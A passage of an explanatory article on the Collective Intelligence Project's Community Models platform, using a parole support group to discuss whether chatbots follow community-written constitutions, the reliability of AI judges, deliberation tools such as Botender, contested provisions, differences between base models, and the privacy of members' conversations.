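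Evaluations avoid the problem of having to get people to use a new chatbot, though CIP hasn't said that it turned to them because people ignored the chatbots. The Second Life Project could turn its rule about lawyers into a test question and see which existing chatbots gave safe advice. If a company then improved its model, members would benefit without switching to another tool. But the company would decide whether to make the change, whereas with Community Models the group could add the rule itself.

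## How much of its promise has been shown?

Letting a group add rules matters only if the chatbot then follows them. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) hasn't published a test of whether any community's chatbot does, or reported whether its own staff's chatbot behaved as they intended. The 2023 experiment with Anthropic didn't directly measure whether the model followed its rules either. In its November 2025 post, CIP suggested that anyone building on the code could next compare their chatbot side by side with ordinary ones.

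### Does the chatbot follow the constitution?

The best evidence that the platform might fulfil its promise comes from outside CIP. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a very similar method. The model drafts an answer with the constitution in its context, then rates the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. It criticises and rewrites the draft only if a rating falls below 3, because needless revision can spoil a good answer.

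With models including GPT-4 and Claude 3, this check produced answers that fitted the constitution better than those from models that had only been given it beforehand. It was especially good at removing rare but serious violations, which someone on parole has most reason to fear. Bell and colleagues think it works because models are better at detecting violations than at avoiding them. But they used an AI judge to score the answers, so both the method and the evidence for it depend on language models being good at judging answers.

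CIP's founding engineer, Padolsey, has published reasons to doubt that language models are reliable judges. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes tests of about a dozen models. When eight of them repeatedly chose between a "Response A" and a "Response B", they picked B about 61% of the time. With one style of label, telling the models to avoid position bias increased the bias by more than five percentage points.

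Padolsey also found that models scored clarity about 3.5% lower on average when they judged it last instead of earlier. One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when it scored only clarity, but 4 when it scored several qualities together. Models also generally rated faults such as sexism as milder when they scored them alongside other qualities. A chatbot that checks a draft against a long constitution in one pass might therefore underrate a breach of a single rule, and the order of the rules could affect the result.

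AI judges can also approve work they should reject. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports how 14 models assessed feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school students. The models recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. A similar weakness in the platform's self-check would let many bad drafts through.

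How far these results apply depends on the rule. A good model would probably detect an answer that failed to mention a lawyer before a parole officer, since that is easy to check. Deciding whether an answer is "trauma-informed" takes judgement, and the model's may differ from the members'. Padolsey tested models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### A fair test

A community could test with little effort whether a constitution improves a chatbot's answers and whether voting on it helps. It would put the same questions to three versions of one base model: one with no constitution, one with a constitution written by a single well-informed member, and one with the constitution the group voted for. Members would compare the answers in random order, without knowing which version produced them. If they prefer the answers from both constitutions to those from the plain model, written rules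 help. If they also prefer the group's constitution to the single author's, voting has added something. The second comparison matters for the Second Life Project, where one or two people may have supplied the best rule.

The questions could come partly from the constitution. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write 40 questions for each of the 75 principles in the 2023 public constitution, 3,000 in all, and used AI judges to rank different models' answers. A community would need far fewer questions. It should also collect questions that members have asked, because questions based on the constitution can't reveal needs that the constitution doesn't cover.

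A panel of AI judges would be a poor substitute for the members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli found that nine leading models gave only about as much information as two independent judges, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

If ten members each compared ten pairs of answers, they would give 100 verdicts. If they had no preference and their verdicts were independent, a given version would win more than 60 of the 100 only about 2% of the time. Members should judge separately whether an answer followed the rules and whether it was useful. For Second Life, a parole lawyer should also check the advice, since members might like an answer without knowing it was legally wrong.

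### Principles or cases?

A chatbot that followed its rules perfectly would still disappoint a group that had voted for the wrong ones. The case for voting on principles is that one sentence can cover many questions that nobody foresaw, as the rule about lawyers does. But CIP found that people tended to offer abstract values before concrete needs. People can easily agree that a chatbot should "be fair", but it is much harder to say what that means for its answers. The platform's voting rule may make this worse, because a vague statement gives people little reason to object and so can win high agreement in every opinion group, while a precise one may lose votes.

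In *Botender*, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026) instead built a tool that lets members of a Discord server, an online chat community, design a shared bot by reacting to examples of its behaviour. A member proposes a task in plain language, stating when the bot should act and what it should do. The software looks for wording that is ambiguous, too narrow or likely to harm the community, and writes five test messages that expose the problem. Members see how the bot would reply to each message and vote on whether the reply is good.

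Members can reword the task. The software reruns the saved examples after each change, so they can see if an old fault has come back. By default, the bot adopts a task once three people have voted for it, and each must judge at least one example before voting.

In an online study, 90 people each compared five of Botender's examples with five ordinary test cases for the same bot. Most thought Botender's set revealed more ways to improve the instructions. Kuo and colleagues then gave the tool to 31 people in six Discord communities for five days. The participants made 137 proposals, saved 800 examples and adopted 69 tasks. They said 59% of their edits responded to specific examples and 37% to general issues.

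The examples also changed people's minds in ways that would have been hard to predict from the instructions alone. One group hesitated to approve a "gaslighting" bot after seeing how it dismissed people's feelings. Another had doubts about a task that mentioned religion, but agreed to it after seeing examples of the bot handling the subject appropriately.

Thirty of the 31 participants wanted to keep using Botender, but this doesn't show that it would solve CIP's problem of low use. The researchers paid each person $100, required them to create or edit a proposal every day, and ended the study after five days. They also didn't compare Botender with voting on principles. Botender doesn't protect minorities as CIP's method is meant to. In the largest server, which had 429 members, six people took part and three votes were enough to adopt a task.

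The two methods could work together. Second Life's members could vote on a principle, see how the chatbot applied it to the drink-driving question, and reword it before adopting it. After its pilots, CIP moved in this direction by advising groups to start with questions that ChatGPT consistently gets wrong for them.

### Whose consensus?

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, describes the collective process as "a kind of rule by the majority". This understates the protection for minorities in the 2023 experiment, where a statement needed strong support in both opinion groups. The drawback of such a strict standard is that anything members seriously dispute stays out of the constitution.

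Leaving a dispute out of the rules doesn't make the chatbot neutral. On Computer Says Maybe, CIP's Zarinah Agnew gave "never advise me to call the police" as an example of a rule someone might propose. If most former prisoners in a community supported it but members who had escaped violent partners opposed it, the rule would fail. When someone in danger asked the chatbot what to do, the base model would give whatever advice its maker had trained it to give, so the company's view would prevail even though no member had voted for it.

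*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping such disagreements in the text by marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. The last column below shows how Second Life might use these marks.

| Mark | Meaning | Possible use by Second Life |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Members agree after discussion | Recommend a lawyer before a parole officer |
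| Contested | Members still disagree in good faith about values | Whether to suggest calling the police |
| Underdetermined | The group deliberately leaves the matter to the circumstances | What a person's own parole conditions allow |

For a contested provision, the constitution would include a main version and one or more minority versions, with a note of who supports each and why. To stop people from marking provisions as contested just to avoid hard decisions, Beltoft and colleagues set three conditions. The disagreement must survive informed discussion, belong to a recognisable part of the community rather than just to individuals, and concern values rather than facts. The chatbot could then explain the different positions or refer the user to a person.

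Beltoft and colleagues designed this process for national AI models, with Denmark as their example, and have tested it only in a simulation. In the simulation, 1,000 citizens sent proposals to a committee of 50, half of whom were developers assumed to be honest. The process reliably kept out harmful rules even when up to 55% of the citizens tried to insert them. But it couldn't keep up with the ordinary workload, even when everyone was honest. An average of 465 items were still waiting at the end, and only 77% of the harmless proposals had got into the constitution. A small community with one volunteer editor would need a much lighter version.

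Any consensus also depends on who votes. CIP's *Welcome to Community Models* invites people to sign up, join polls and create chatbots, and mentions no check that they belong to the community. It can also be unclear who belongs. Most of Second Life's wider community around 2020 had never been in prison. They might understand parole well from knowing people on it, but a bad rule wouldn't put their own freedom at risk. If everyone voted, the former prisoners, like teachers in a poll full of parents, might not form their own opinion group.

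An organiser has to decide whom to invite before anyone can vote. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has this problem, since whoever designs a procedure makes choices that nobody has yet authorised. They ask designers to be open about how much power participants have, because asking for opinions doesn't oblige anyone to act on them. A group using Community Models could publish who set up the poll, how many members voted and who edited the result.

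### Who controls the chatbot?

A community can edit the rules and switch base models, which gives it more control than the American public had over the model in the 2023 experiment. But the company that owns a base model can change or withdraw it without asking the community.

The same rules might have a different effect on a different model. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models 400 clinical dilemmas, first without a constitution and then with each of three. Other models scored the answers from 0 to 2 on four principles of medical ethics. A constitution based on World Health Organization guidance raised Phi-4's score from 1.58 to 1.77 but lowered Llama-3-8B's from 1.57 to 1.25. One based on the American Medical Association's principles raised both scores.

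Those are small, older models, and a leading one would probably not fail so badly. But small open models are the kind a community could run on its own computer to avoid depending on a company. Yang and colleagues suggest rejecting any constitution that lowers a model's score on any of the four principles by more than 0.1. A community could likewise rerun its test questions on a new base model and keep the old one if the answers got worse. This would work only while the company still offered the old model.

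For people on parole, control over their information may matter more than control over the rules. CIP assures members of privacy from one another, but Second Life's members were worried about parole agents.

Several organisations may handle a question typed into the platform. The Collective Intelligence Project's developer guide lists a database, Anthropic's model and an outside login service called Clerk, so whoever runs the site handles both the user's account and the question. Anthropic probably doesn't receive the user's name, since the whole site shares one key. But the question alone could identify the person asking. For example, few people in San Francisco are on life parole with a new drink-driving charge. It isn't clear from the guide whether the database keeps conversations, or for how long.

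If any organisation keeps the conversations, a court could order it to hand them over. Talking to a chatbot doesn't normally carry the lawyer-client privilege that Second Life's organiser once wanted for members. Before calling the chatbot a safe place to ask questions, the group would need to know who can read the conversations, when they are deleted, and what would happen if a parole agent asked for them.

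A community's name on the chatbot could make these risks easier to forget. Agnew said on the podcast that people often trust their chatbots but not the companies that make them. CIP's Divya Siddarth doubted that users connect the chatbot with the company until someone asks. Members might trust a chatbot called Second Life because they trust Second Life, and tell it things they would never send to a technology company.

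If a group ran a model on its own computer, it wouldn't have to send questions to a company, and some creative writers want this for their own work. *Seed Bank, Co-op, Stoop Swap* (Guo, Schnitzler and Gero, 2026) describes four online workshops in which more than 100 writers imagined governing their own language model. They compared it to things like a community garden, a seed bank and the graffiti in a bar's bathroom. Many wanted a small model on their own computer, partly so they could use it with private journals, and accepted that it would be less capable.

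They also wanted things that a list of rules can't provide. They cared about what writing was used to train the model, and wanted contributors to be able to renew or withdraw their consent. Many preferred a community based on shared values to one with formal entry requirements, although they worried about who would shape the model. Most wanted recognition more than payment, and recognition could mean sensing their influence in the model's writing.

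These were volunteers interested in more ethical AI, and the organisers had asked them to think about community governance. Other groups may want something different. People on parole, for example, might prefer to leave no trace of themselves in a chatbot. Community Models also can't give a group any say over the text a company used to train the base model.

CIP could, however, adopt the writers' idea that consent should expire. Some of them wanted a model to fade, or to have a "kill switch", if its community stopped taking part. The chatbots in CIP's library stay online whether or not their communities still support them. CIP could ask each group to renew its constitution every year, and take the chatbot down if nobody did.
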